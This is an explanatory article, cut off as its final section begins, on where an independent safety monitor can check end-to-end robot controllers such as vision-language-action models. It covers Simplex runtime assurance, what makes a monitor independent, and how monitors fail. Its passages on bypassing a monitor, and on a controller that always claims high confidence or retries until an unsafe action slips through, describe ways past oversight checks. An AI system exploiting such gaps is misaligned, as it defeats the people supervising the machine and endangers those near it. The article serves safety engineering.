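# Where an independent safety monitor can intervene in end-to-end robot control

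## Modular and end-to-end robot control

A robot controller is the software that turns sensor readings into movement. For decades engineers built it as a chain of separate programs: one found the objects in a camera image, another planned a path around them and a third drove the motors. Roboticists call this a modular pipeline, or sense-plan-act. An end-to-end controller replaces the chain with one neural network, which developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into robot actions. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026), a review of self-driving designs, describes an early example, ALVINN, a three-layer network that steered a vehicle in 1989 using a camera and a laser range finder. Today's networks are much larger, and for robot arms the usual form is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions.

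Moving from modular to end-to-end control can limit what a safety monitor is able to check. A safety monitor is any component that assesses risk while the robot runs and can trigger an intervention. In a modular pipeline, programs pass each other explicit results, such as a list of objects or a planned path, which a monitor can read. An end-to-end controller does not have to produce any of these results. If it doesn't, an independent monitor (roughly, one that a fault in the controller cannot also disable or mislead) has to use whatever it can still observe between the instruction and the motors.

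### One task through a modular pipeline

Suppose a person sits at a table with one hand resting ten centimetres from a cup, and a robot arm has to pick up the cup.

In a modular pipeline, the perception program converts the camera images into a short list of objects and their coordinates, such as a cup and a hand, perhaps with sizes and speeds. A prediction program may add an estimate of where the hand will be over the next few seconds. The planning program uses the list to compute a path for the arm, usually a timed series of joint positions, that ends with the gripper around the cup and keeps clear of the hand. The control program turns that path into motor commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the same order for self-driving cars, where the path is a trajectory on the road and the control program commands steering, throttle and brakes.

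Some robot arms still use this modular design. *TiPToP* (2026) presents a system that takes a pair of stereo images and an instruction, interprets them with pretrained vision and language models, and searches for a feasible sequence of grasps and motions. The system outputs joint trajectories with gripper commands. Because perception, planning and execution are separate modules, its developers can trace a failure to one of them.

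Each handover allows a different test. A checker that reads the object list can compare it with a second sensor: if the list holds one cup, and a depth camera shows something else of similar size ten centimetres away, the list is incomplete and the arm should not start. The planned path allows a stronger test, because it covers the whole movement before any of it has happened. A checker can compute where every part of the arm will be at every moment, measure the distance to the hand, and accept the path only if

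$$\min_{t,\,i}\; \mathrm{dist}\big(\text{arm part } i \text{ at time } t,\ \text{hand}\big) \;\ge\; d_{\min}$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the required clearance. The choice of clearance decides whether the robot is any use. With the hand ten centimetres from the cup, a clearance of fifteen rejects every possible grasp, while a clearance of five permits an approach from the far side. A check like this, which accepts or rejects a proposal without changing it, is a gate. At the motor commands a checker can still enforce limits on joint position, speed and force, but those commands contain nothing about hands or cups.

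All this makes a modular pipeline easier to inspect, but not necessarily safe. If perception misses the hand, the planner may route the arm through it, and a distance check that takes the hand's position from the same faulty list will pass the path. Kapse gives a driving example in which one misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and then a collision. The explicit results also lose information. As Kapse notes, an object detector typically outputs a box and a class label and drops the rest of the scene. In the cup example, the list records a hand but not that the person is looking at the cup and has started to lean forward.

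### The same task through a VLA

A VLA uses the same images to control the same motors, but without producing the list or the full path. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes three parts in modern VLAs: a visual encoder that converts images into numerical features, a language backbone that combines those features with the instruction, and an action decoder that outputs movement.

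π0.7, a model that the US company Physical Intelligence published in April 2026, is a well-documented example. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe what happens at each step. The model receives images from up to four cameras, up to six history frames per camera, the robot's joint positions and a text prompt. For the cup, the prompt might give "clear the table" as the task and "pick up the cup" as the current subtask. A vision-language model of 4 billion parameters, which includes the vision encoder, converts all of this into activations, which are large arrays of numbers. The hand is in the images, so it probably affects those numbers somewhere. But no entry carries the label "hand" or a set of coordinates, and nobody designed the arrays for a second program to interpret.

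A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, takes the activations as input and generates an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. The network outputs the whole chunk at once, and the robot executes some or all of it before the network runs again. *VLAFlow* (2026) uses the same two-part layout. Its action expert reuses stored context from several depths of the vision-language model instead of encoding the images again. A distance check therefore cannot directly use the data passed between the two parts of the controller.

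In π0.7, a chunk has 50 steps, each specifying either target joint positions or a target pose for the gripper. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps per second, so on them a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 steps before a new chunk replaces the rest.

The chunk then goes to the low-level controller, the fast conventional program that turns each requested movement into motor commands. Where the target is a gripper pose, the software first solves the inverse kinematics, which means finding joint angles that would put the gripper there. A simple proportional-derivative (PD) controller then drives each joint. In its textbook form it computes

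$$\text{torque} = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

so that the push on a joint grows with its remaining distance from the target and shrinks as the joint speeds up. The inputs are joint angles and joint speeds. There is no camera in this loop, and the formula treats a target on the far side of a person's hand like any other target.

*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) reports that some systems do not check the numbers at this last handover: the deployment script of OpenVLA, a widely used open-source VLA, sends the network's raw outputs to the motors with no bounds check, and π0, an ancestor of π0.7, streams its actions over a network connection without validation. Many industrial arms enforce joint limits in their own firmware, which helps a little, but an arm can still hit the hand of the person at the table while well within those limits.

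### Tokens, flow matching and diffusion

VLAs generate actions in two main ways, which differ in how fast the controller runs and what a monitor can observe inside it.

One way to control a robot with a language model is to treat movement as text. Developers divide the range of each action value into a fixed set of bins, so that "move 3 cm to the left" becomes, say, bin 141 of 256, and the model outputs these bin numbers one after another, as it would words. RT-2 and OpenVLA work this way. The method reuses the whole machinery of language models, but Li and colleagues point out that the delay grows with the number of values per action, which is a problem at high control rates. According to *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026), a tokenizer called FAST makes training more efficient by compressing a whole chunk of actions into fewer tokens.

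The other way outputs continuous numbers. Simply training a network to predict the average correct movement works badly, and the cup shows why. If half of the human demonstrations pass to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, the average goes through the middle. Diffusion and flow matching avoid the averaging by starting from random noise and refining it, step by step, into one definite movement. In flow matching, developers take a demonstrated chunk $A$ and a random array $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and draw a straight line between them:

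$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

The velocity along this line is $A - \epsilon$. During training, the network receives the mixture $x_\tau$, the value of $\tau$ and the encoded images and instruction, and learns to predict that velocity. At run time there is no demonstrated chunk, so the robot's software starts with fresh noise, then repeatedly uses the network to predict a velocity and moves a small step along it. π0.7 takes five equal steps. Diffusion policies also refine noise repeatedly, usually with more steps.

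Each method gives a monitor different information. A token generator assigns a probability to every token it outputs, and a monitor with access to the model can read those probabilities. They measure how likely each token is given the training data, not whether the movement is safe. A flow-matching generator's output is still partly noise until the last step, and the result depends on the random starting point, so two runs on the same image of a cup can move the hand past it on different sides. A good movement in an earlier test therefore tells a developer something about the distribution of possible movements, but a monitor still has to check the chunk that the robot is about to execute.

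The two methods can be combined. Physical Intelligence trains the vision-language part of π0.7 to predict FAST tokens and blocks the action expert's training signal from flowing back into that part. The action expert produces the movement by flow matching.

Repeated refinement takes time. *AdaVLA* (2026) profiles a model that makes one pass through the vision-language part and then ten flow-matching steps, and finds that the steps take nearly twice as long as the pass. *MambaAct* (2026) calls the computation needed for inference a major bottleneck for real-time control, and replaces the action expert of π0.5, another predecessor of π0.7, with one a tenth of its size. This cut refinement time by 65% on LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, and by 59% on a real robot, while the mean success rate on LIBERO rose by about one percentage point. Faster refinement would let a robot use new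 images more often, or leave some time for a safety check.

### Slow and fast networks

Because the large model is slow and movement has to be smooth, many developers now split the controller into a slow part and a fast part. *GR00T N1* (2025), an open model for humanoid robots, has a vision-language module (System 2) that interprets the scene and the instruction, followed by a diffusion transformer (System 1) that generates the motion. Both parts still belong to one controller, and the split alone does not give a monitor anything to read.

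π0.7 adds layers above this that do produce something readable. A high-level policy, built on the same architecture, writes the next subtask in words. A separate world model, meaning here a learned model that generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, turns the subtask into pictures of the intended result. The pictures take 1.25 seconds to generate on four H100 processors, and the system refreshes them whenever the subtask changes or after four seconds. The arm keeps moving in the meantime. The action model needs between 38 and 127 milliseconds per chunk on a single H100, depending on how many images it takes in.

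A monitor could read the subtask "pick up the cup" and look at a generated picture of a gripper around a cup, but both are inputs to the action model, which may not follow them. Ai and colleagues report that if a robot always did the same thing in a given scene during training, the resulting model often ignores the instruction there and repeats the trained behavior. They tested this by asking for the reverse of a trained routine, with dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin. Earlier models did poorly, and π0.7 did much better. In a second test, moving food from a microwave back to the fridge, π0.7 depended on the generated pictures to succeed.

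### What the action chunk leaves out

In the cup example, the chunk is a table of up to fifty rows, each containing target positions and a value for the gripper. A monitor with its own camera and a geometric model of the arm can use this table to compute where the gripper will travel over the next second and how close that path comes to the hand.

The monitor cannot determine why the path runs where it does. Suppose the chunk takes the gripper past a person's hand at a distance of five centimetres. The network's activations may encode the hand accurately, and the training demonstrations may have contained many passes at that distance. Or the hand may have had no effect on the output, and the shortest route to the cup happened to leave five centimetres. The monitor receives the same numbers in both cases. The difference affects the robot's behaviour only when the person moves, and by then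 the monitor has already approved the chunk.

An experiment in *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) suggests that the second case is common. Huang, Chang and colleagues trained two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on demonstrations in which obstacles stood on the table but never blocked the way. They then put the same kinds of obstacle directly on the robot's usual path in two tasks, with twenty trials per task for each model. Without any safeguard, the arm hit the obstacle in every trial, yet it completed the task in 30% to 70% of them. The obstacles were in full view of the cameras in both training and testing, but the networks still moved the arm competently into them. Twenty tabletop trials per condition is a small sample, and the training data made this result likely. Even so, the experiment shows that sensible movement doesn't guarantee that a robot has registered what is in front of it.

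Gupta found a related limit in monitoring a robot's commands. In simulation, he monitored a policy called ACT, which outputs continuous action chunks, as it controlled a two-armed robot passing a cube between its grippers. The policy failed in 38% of episodes. Counting how often it exceeded a speed limit separated failures from successes no better than chance (a score of 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), because the failed actions were wrong for the task but physically unremarkable. Gupta argues that an action is correct only in relation to the observation and the instruction, which a check on the action alone leaves out. His results come from a single-author preprint without real robots, but this argument hardly depends on them.

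The chunk is also short. A planner in a modular pipeline outputs the whole route to the cup, so a gate can reject a movement that becomes unsafe only at the end. A chunk from π0.7 covers one second, and the robot normally discards at least half of it. A monitor may approve three harmless chunks in a row, and by the fourth the arm may have no path left except across the person's wrist.

### Why developers accept the loss

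Developers build end-to-end systems mainly because hand-built pipelines cope badly with variety. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe engineers spending years on extra rules for rare traffic situations, because there is no practical limit to the situations that can arise. They also cite the cost of sensors and detailed maps, and the labour of keeping everything calibrated. Version 12 of Tesla's driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network. On early operational evidence, Nebot and Berrio Perez judge that end-to-end learning is becoming a dominant commercial strategy, although Waymo, which combines cameras, lidar and radar, has built up a substantial safety record.

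The complaints about modular arms are similar. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) lists what such a system may have to run for one task: several perception models, geometric processing, a planner or optimizer, an environment for executing generated code, and an interface for the particular robot. Each adds delay and engineering work. The paper also argues that when the general-purpose model in a modular pipeline is not good enough, there is no single way to train it further on robot movement, because other components produce the movement. An end-to-end network can improve from any recording of the task. Joint training also lets it keep whatever information helps the movement, including context that a box and a label would leave out.

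Current results give this argument some support. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks π0.7 saw in training, including making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, with no extra training for each task. For new tasks, or familiar tasks on a robot that had never performed them, success falls to between 60% and 80%. In one test, the model folded shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, although its training data contained no folding on those arms. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who were also trying the task on those arms for the first time.

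These are the company's own measurements. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions whether the tasks were really new. In one showcased task, the model loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, but only with step-by-step spoken guidance, and The Decoder found that the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and placing a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues concede that with a dataset of this size they can hardly determine which tasks count as unseen. If the developer cannot tell which situations are out of distribution (unlike anything in the training data), nobody can give a monitor a list of familiar situations and set it to be strict in all others.

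The figures also measure task completion. The scoring rules for π0.7 mostly award points for finished steps, such as tamping coffee or closing a box, and include little about how close the arm came to anyone. An 80% success rate is impressive for folding shirts, but it doesn't show whether the arm would avoid a person's hand beside the cup.

Commercial use is going ahead regardless. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* announced a trial service in which other firms upload their data, fine-tune the company's models and run them over the internet. The company argues that general models substantially reduce the data and effort needed for a new task. This arrangement may limit what a monitor can observe, because a customer who reaches the model through a gateway can always inspect the actions it returns but may have no access to its activations.

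Few systems are purely modular or purely end to end. *TiPToP* is modular but uses large pretrained networks for perception. π0.7 generates movement end to end but also outputs its subtasks as text. Kapse describes hybrids that combine explicit map-based planning with learned processing of sensor data. Some driving systems train all their components jointly but still output detected objects and a planned path. It is therefore more useful to know which intermediate results a robot's controller produces, and whether the movement depends on them, than whether the controller is labelled modular or end to end.

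### How much time a check has

A monitor that can read everything must still finish its check before the arm reaches its target. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the VLA runs 15 times per second and the low-level controller 1,000 times per second. Each VLA action therefore lasts about 67 milliseconds, or about 67 controller steps, during which the controller corrects the joints towards a fixed target.

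Suppose the robot executes a chunk of ten actions, lasting 0.67 seconds, before the network receives a new image. A hand moving at an unhurried 0.5 metres per second travels 33 centimetres in that time. The person at the table needs only 0.2 seconds to reach the cup ten centimetres away, which is equivalent to three VLA actions or 200 controller steps. If they start reaching just after the robot takes an image, their hand is on the cup for more than two thirds of the chunk, but the remaining actions are still based on an image that shows the hand at rest.

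π0.7's published settings give similar intervals. At 50 Hz, 15 or 25 steps last 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. On the heavier UR5e arms, which run at 20 Hz, they last 0.75 or 1.25 seconds, long enough for the hand to travel 38 to 63 centimetres. The computing time adds to these intervals, because the robot keeps executing the old chunk while the model computes the next one. In the slowest configuration on a 50 Hz robot, the last action before the robot switches to the new chunk depends on an image that is about 0.63 seconds old.

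A shorter chunk would help only up to a point. At 50 Hz a step lasts 20 milliseconds, and π0.7 needs at least 38 milliseconds to produce a chunk, so it cannot use a new observation at every step. Chunks also make motion smoother and more consistent over time, as Li and colleagues note, so developers have a reason to keep them even as hardware improves.

An independent monitor can have its own camera or distance sensor and can interrupt a chunk of actions halfway through. Gupta's software for checking positions and speeds takes under 13 microseconds per inference step, so it fits easily within a one-millisecond controller cycle. A check that needs a large vision model is too slow for that cycle and has to run further upstream, where it has more time but uses an older image of the scene. The arm keeps moving while it brakes, so any check near the motors has to trigger a stop while there is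 still enough distance to brake.

The table lists where a check can be placed, in order from the instruction to the space around the robot. The times come from the examples above.

| Where the check sits | What is visible there | Time to react |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The requested task ("pick up the cup"); nothing about the motion | No deadline from the motion, since the arm has not moved |
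| Written plan | The next subtask in words and, in π0.7, generated pictures of the intended result; many VLAs produce neither | Seconds: π0.7 refreshes its pictures after at most 4 s, while the arm keeps moving |
| Network internals | Activations and, in token-based models, token probabilities; no labelled objects and no stated reason | Roughly the computing time of one chunk: 38 to 127 ms in π0.7 |
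| Action chunk | Target positions for the next second or so; not why the network chose them | A brief pause before the first action, then whatever remains of the chunk: up to 0.67 s in the 15 Hz example |
| Single command | One target, with current joint positions and speeds | 67 ms between VLA actions at 15 Hz; 1 ms between controller steps at 1 kHz |
| Motor power | Whether the motors have power and how much current they draw; nothing about the task | Available at any moment, but the arm still needs its braking time |
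| Workspace | Positions and speeds of people and arm, if separate sensors measure them | Distance divided by closing speed: 0.6 s for a hand 30 cm away that approaches at 0.5 m/s |

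## What makes a safety monitor independent

A check anywhere between the instruction and the motors is useful only if it keeps working when the controller goes wrong. The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s, outside neural network research. It lets operators run new software without having to trust it, and was meant for industrial and defence systems whose operators were afraid to change their software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory where researchers had found a way to improve the product, but the line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had brought the whole process down.

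### The Simplex architecture

Simplex has an unverified controller, which does the normal work, and a much simpler fallback controller, which engineers have verified. The fallback only has to keep the system safe, and it may do the actual job badly or not at all. A monitor and a switch determine which of the two controls the motors. With a VLA as the unverified controller, each step runs as follows:

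1. The VLA proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state to which this command would lead.
3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state, the switch passes the command to the motors.
4. If not, the switch gives the motors to the fallback.

Phan (2019) calls a command that fails the test in step 3 an unrecoverable action. The state it leads to may look harmless. Suppose the gripper is 20 centimetres from a person's hand, and each moves towards the other at 0.5 metres per second. If the fallback brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, the arm stops in 0.2 seconds. In that time the arm travels 5 centimetres and the hand travels 10, so braking now leaves a gap of 5 centimetres. One more VLA action at 15 Hz would narrow the gap by almost 7 centimetres before braking began, and the arm would hit the hand while still moving. The monitor therefore has to reject that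 action, even though the gripper would still be 13 centimetres from the hand when the action ended.

Checking whether a command might make the system unstable is easier than judging whether it is correct. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with sorting. Nobody may be able to rule out bugs in a fast, complicated sorting program, but a short program can check whether a list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. Sha concedes that for physical systems it may be impossible to determine whether a command is correct, so the monitor rejects only commands that might make the system unstable. A robot arm under Simplex may therefore pick up the wrong cup, as long as it can always stop in time.

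Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and new to that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions in which the secondary controller can fly it.

Engineers now use "runtime assurance" for any design that lets an unverified controller act only while a trusted monitor and fallback can still keep the system safe. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend Simplex for machines that use foundation models, the large pretrained networks on which VLAs are built. They describe Simplex as separating a controller's capability from its authority over the machine. But the monitor they propose reads explicit descriptions of objects and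 their relations, which a VLA does not have to produce.

### Black-Box Simplex

In the original design, engineers have to prove in advance that the fallback is safe, which is often the hardest part for complicated machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with a check at every step, so neither the main controller nor the fallback needs verification, and the monitor doesn't need access to the internals of either.

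The monitor always stores one sequence of commands that it has already checked, for example "brake, then stay still". When the main controller proposes a command, the fallback controller builds a sequence that starts with this command and ends somewhere safe. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If every state along the way is acceptable, and every later state would be too if the last command repeated forever, the new sequence replaces the stored one and the robot executes its first command. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the robot executes the next command of the old sequence. The main controller regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes.

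Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system then stays safe whatever the two controllers output, because the robot only executes commands from a checked sequence, and only another checked sequence can replace it. A monitor that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so they also prove that the main controller's commands go through unchanged if that controller always leaves a way to recover and the fallback and monitor always find it.

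In a simulated test of Black-Box Simplex, twelve robots crossed a circle and had to stay at least 1.7 units apart. The monitor rejected the proposed command ten times, all the robots arrived, and the smallest separation was 1.724 units. In another test, neural networks for collision avoidance let two of three simulated F-16 aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. When the positions of seven robots were uncertain, computing every state they might reach took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop. That is fast enough to check each VLA action, but too slow for a controller that runs 1,000 times per second.

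The monitor needs a correct model of how the system moves, an accurate reading of its present state and a safe sequence to start from. These requirements are harder to meet when a robot arm works next to a person, because nobody has an equation that predicts how a person's hand will move. A developer can instead assume a maximum hand speed and require the arm to be safe against every movement up to that speed, though the arm will then stop more often.

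### Four kinds of independence

Both versions of Simplex rely on the monitor being independent of the controller. Independence involves at least four conditions, and a robot can meet some but not others.

A monitor should not share parameters or training data with the controller, because it may then make the same mistakes. Sha and colleagues point out that running one program on several computers and taking the majority output gives no protection against a design error, since every copy contains it. Networks that are not copies can also share errors. If the VLA and a second network that judges its actions learned to recognize hands from the same photographs, and few of those showed work gloves, both may miss a gloved hand beside the cup. If each network misses a hand once in 100 cases and the misses are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. If the monitor instead misses half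 of the hands that the controller misses, both fail together once in 200.

Separate sensors matter because even a completely different program cannot detect what is missing from its input. If the arm blocks the only camera's view of the hand, neither the VLA nor the monitor can see the hand. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data to test how much a second sensor helps *PIER*, a software gate that approves robot actions based on sensor scores. In 120 cases with noisy scores, the gripper had lost contact or the object was slipping. A gate that used vision alone wrongly approved 97 of them, and one that also used touch approved 5. Adding touch also raised the number of good cases wrongly stopped from 31 to 57 out of 120. The test made the drop in wrong approvals likely, because the simulated faults affected only the touch scores, but catching faults that existing sensors miss is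 also the usual reason for adding one. When both sensors gave falsely reassuring readings, the gate approved all 120 bad cases.

A monitor on the same computer as the VLA stops when that computer crashes. It can also fail less visibly if the VLA takes more processor time than usual and delays the monitor's stop command until after the arm has reached the hand. Sha and colleagues suggest giving the safety program its own memory and a higher priority. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware so that they cannot crash the monitor's operating system. Sha proposes putting the trusted part in an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task, where operating-system faults cannot affect it. The hardware a monitor needs depends on what it checks. Gupta's position and speed checks could run on a small processor, while a monitor built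 on a large vision model would need its own graphics processor.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated this kind of protection in public. A computer balanced an inverted pendulum, and members of the audience could put any bug into the control software while it ran. According to the report, the control never got worse. In a version with three computers, even an attacker with full administrator rights on one of them could not degrade the control.

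The remaining condition is that every command must pass the check before it reaches the motors. In Simplex, the safety program handles all communication between the untrusted software and the outside. OpenVLA's deployment script has no such check, so a monitor could record a dangerous command but not stop it. A partial bypass is easier to overlook. If the joints and the gripper have separate drivers and the monitor checks only the joint commands, it cannot stop the gripper from closing on a person's finger.

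In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, an unreviewed draft from September 2026, Wan, Xie and colleagues calculate that if a controller can write directly to the motors with probability $p$, the probability of a violation is at least $p$ times the rate at which it chooses unsafe actions. Suppose one command in a hundred bypasses the monitor and one in ten would be unsafe. At 15 commands per second, an unsafe command gets through about once a minute, however good the monitor is. They also describe a bypass that needs no extra wire. If a rule skips the check whenever the controller reports high confidence, a controller that always reports high confidence is never checked.

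### Safety outside the model or inside it

Whether robots need an external monitor at all is disputed. In the February 2026 position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues argue that they do. They distinguish physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, from the safety of decisions and from whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy. No single mechanism covers all three. A filter on motor commands cannot infer when handing over a knife is dangerous, and a language model that could is too slow to prevent a collision.

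The proposed guardrail includes monitors that assess the outputs of perception, planning and control. It also has a decision gate that can reject a plan and an action gate that can change or block individual commands just before they reach the motors. The guardrail should share no parameters, training objectives or optimization procedures with the model it monitors, and as little training data as possible.

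The gates also have to work together. In one of the paper's scenarios, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the arm with the pan in its grip. If the gates exchange information, the robot can slow down, keep one metre from the child instead of the usual 0.3 metres, and put the pan down somewhere else.

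The opposing view is that developers should train the model itself to propose safe actions. Its supporters can point to language models, where training on human feedback has made models follow users' intentions more closely and produce fewer undesirable outputs. Some researchers want to make safety an objective from the start of pretraining. Kim and colleagues accept that such training improves typical behaviour, but object that a trained model can still fail in a situation unlike its training data, with nothing to stop its output from reaching the motors.

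The paper reports no experiments, so the claim of necessity in its title rests on this argument and on invented scenarios. The argument is convincing for physical limits, because a distance check with its own sensor does not become less reliable when the VLA encounters an unfamiliar object. But training still determines how useful the robot is, because a monitor can only block or adjust the controller's commands. If the VLA keeps choosing paths through the person's hand, a good monitor will keep stopping the robot.

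The case for independence is weaker when a monitor judges the safety of decisions. Judging whether it is appropriate to hand over a knife, for example, takes broad knowledge of the world, and the obvious source of that knowledge is another foundation model. Kim and colleagues admit that such a monitor may not be independent. Models from different companies can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, and so fail on the same inputs. The researchers call for ways to measure this dependence but do not offer one. Their monitors also work mainly on explicit outputs such as plans and trajectories. If a VLA outputs only action chunks, the decision gate has no written plan to screen.

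### When the controller can retry

Suppose a monitor meets all these conditions and admits only 5% of unsafe actions. When it rejects an action, an easy response is to let the VLA try again, since a flow-matching model may produce a different movement the next time. Wan and colleagues show that retrying can make the 5% figure almost meaningless.

In their example, every candidate action is unsafe, the monitor tests each one separately, and the robot executes the first that passes. The chance that all $k$ tests correctly reject is $0.95^k$, if the tests are independent, so the chance of admitting an unsafe action is

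$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

The chance that the monitor wrongly approves at least one unsafe action is 40% over 10 tries and 92% over 50. Even a controller that isn't malicious can find the monitor's mistakes by retrying.

How far this applies to a real robot depends on why the monitor makes mistakes. If it has measured the hand in the wrong place, it may make the same mistake about every candidate, and with fully dependent tests the risk stays at 5%. If a learned scoring network makes a different error for each movement, the result may be close to the independent case. The risk can be even higher when no two tests fail together, because the individual risks then add up, and 10 tries give 50%. The synthetic tests of PIER show a similar but small effect. Allowing the gate one new sensor reading after a rejection cut wrongly stopped good cases from 57 to 18 out of 120, but wrongly approved bad cases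 rose from 5 to 7.

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to certify a whole set of actions at once. Before considering any proposal, the monitor works out which states its measurements cannot rule out, such as every position within two centimetres of where it located the hand. It then admits only actions that are safe in all of those states:

$$\hat A = \bigcap_{x \in C} A_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

Here $C$ is the set of possible states, and $A_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is the set of actions that break no safety rule in state $x$ and leave the fallback able to take over. If the proposed action is in $\hat A$, the robot executes it. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

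Retrying no longer helps the controller get an unsafe action past the monitor. If the hand is within the two centimetres and the calculation is correct, every action in the set is safe, however many the VLA proposes. If the hand is somewhere else, the set may contain an unsafe action, but the probability of this error does not grow with the number of proposals. Wan and colleagues prove that, for the worst possible controller, the probability of executing an unsafe action at a given step equals the probability that the set contains one. The original Simplex is a special case, with one proposal per step and full knowledge of the state. Control barrier functions, which limit how fast a robot may approach the edge of its safe region, also define a set of permitted actions, so retrying cannot get an unsafe action through them either if the model and the measured state are correct.

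Over a whole task, the bound is

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

where $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside $C$, $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that the monitor computes the set wrongly at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the remaining risk in the engineers' advance proof about the fallback. With a correct, deterministic calculation, $\varepsilon_t$ is zero. The bound does not mention the controller, so a developer could retrain or replace the VLA without repeating the safety argument. This would be valuable for models that change every few months.

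The assumptions are demanding. Nothing may bypass the monitor, and the monitor may not relax its test because of anything the controller reports. The fallback has to work from every state that the permitted actions can reach. Someone also has to supply $A_{\text{safe}}$, and the draft does not specify how.

The estimate of the state has to hold for the whole task and for any controller. A 1% risk of error at each step is too high because, at 15 steps per second, the risks add up to 100% in under seven seconds, and the bound on total risk then guarantees nothing. Separate 95% ranges for 13 coordinates also don't give 95% coverage for all of them together. If the errors are independent, the joint coverage is only 51%. An estimate calibrated on one VLA's movements may also stop being valid when another VLA moves the arm differently.

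### States that a monitor cannot distinguish

Certifying a set keeps the robot safe by rejecting anything doubtful. How much it has to reject depends on the sensors. Suppose a cloth lies next to the cup and may have a hand underneath. The quickest route to the cup presses down on the cloth, which is safe only if there is no hand there.

Wan and colleagues prove a limit for any monitor in this position:

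$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

The false-admission risk, $\alpha$, is the largest allowed probability of certifying a set that contains an unsafe action when the hand is present. The loss of usefulness, $\beta$, is the probability of rejecting this movement when the hand is absent. The distinguishability of the two states, $\delta$, is the total variation distance between the distributions of the monitor's observations in them, which is the largest difference between the two states in the probability of any observable event. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap.

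The proof is short enough for a reader to check without relying on peer review. When the hand is there, the monitor admits the movement with probability at most $\alpha$. The monitor's output depends only on what it observes and possibly its own randomness, so the probability of admitting the movement can differ between the two states by at most $\delta$. When there is no hand, that probability is therefore at most $\alpha + \delta$. If the risk $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the distinguishability $\delta$ is 0.1, the monitor can admit the safe movement at most 11% of the time and must stop it at least 89% of the time.

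A monitor that receives the same readings in two situations has to respond to both in the same way. If a cloth and a hand produce the same readings, a monitor that lets the arm press on the cloth will sometimes let it press on a hand, and one that stops the arm to protect the hand will also stop it when there is only a cloth. Choosing at random divides the errors between the two situations. A larger network or a longer computation does not help, because the readings do not contain the information needed to tell the situations apart.

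More readings help a monitor distinguish two states only if the readings differ between them. Wan and colleagues show that, under the standard assumption of a linear sensor with random noise, their upper limit on distinguishability grows with the square root of the number of observations. If no available measurement responds to the difference between the states, distinguishability stays at zero no matter how many measurements the monitor takes. For example, fifty more pictures of a thick cloth may not help reveal a hand underneath, but a thermal camera might detect it immediately.

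The same limit applies to a monitor that reads only the VLA's action chunks. If the VLA does not respond to the hand, its chunks have the same distribution whether or not a hand is present. The monitor then cannot detect the hand in the case where the controller most needs checking.

Under the theorem, a robot with limited sensors can still be safe. The arm can take a path that is safe in both states because it avoids the cloth. Or the designers can rule out one of the states in advance, for instance with a fence that keeps people away from the table. If neither is possible, the monitor has to hand over to the fallback, which could mean holding still if the arm has not yet touched the cloth.

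## Checking instructions and written plans before the robot moves

Physical checks on speed, force or distance can miss some hazards even when the sensors detect everything. Suppose someone tells the robot arm to put a kitchen knife in a basket of toys. The arm can pass every check by moving slowly and gently, within its joint limits and with nobody else in the room. A child may later reach into the basket and get cut.

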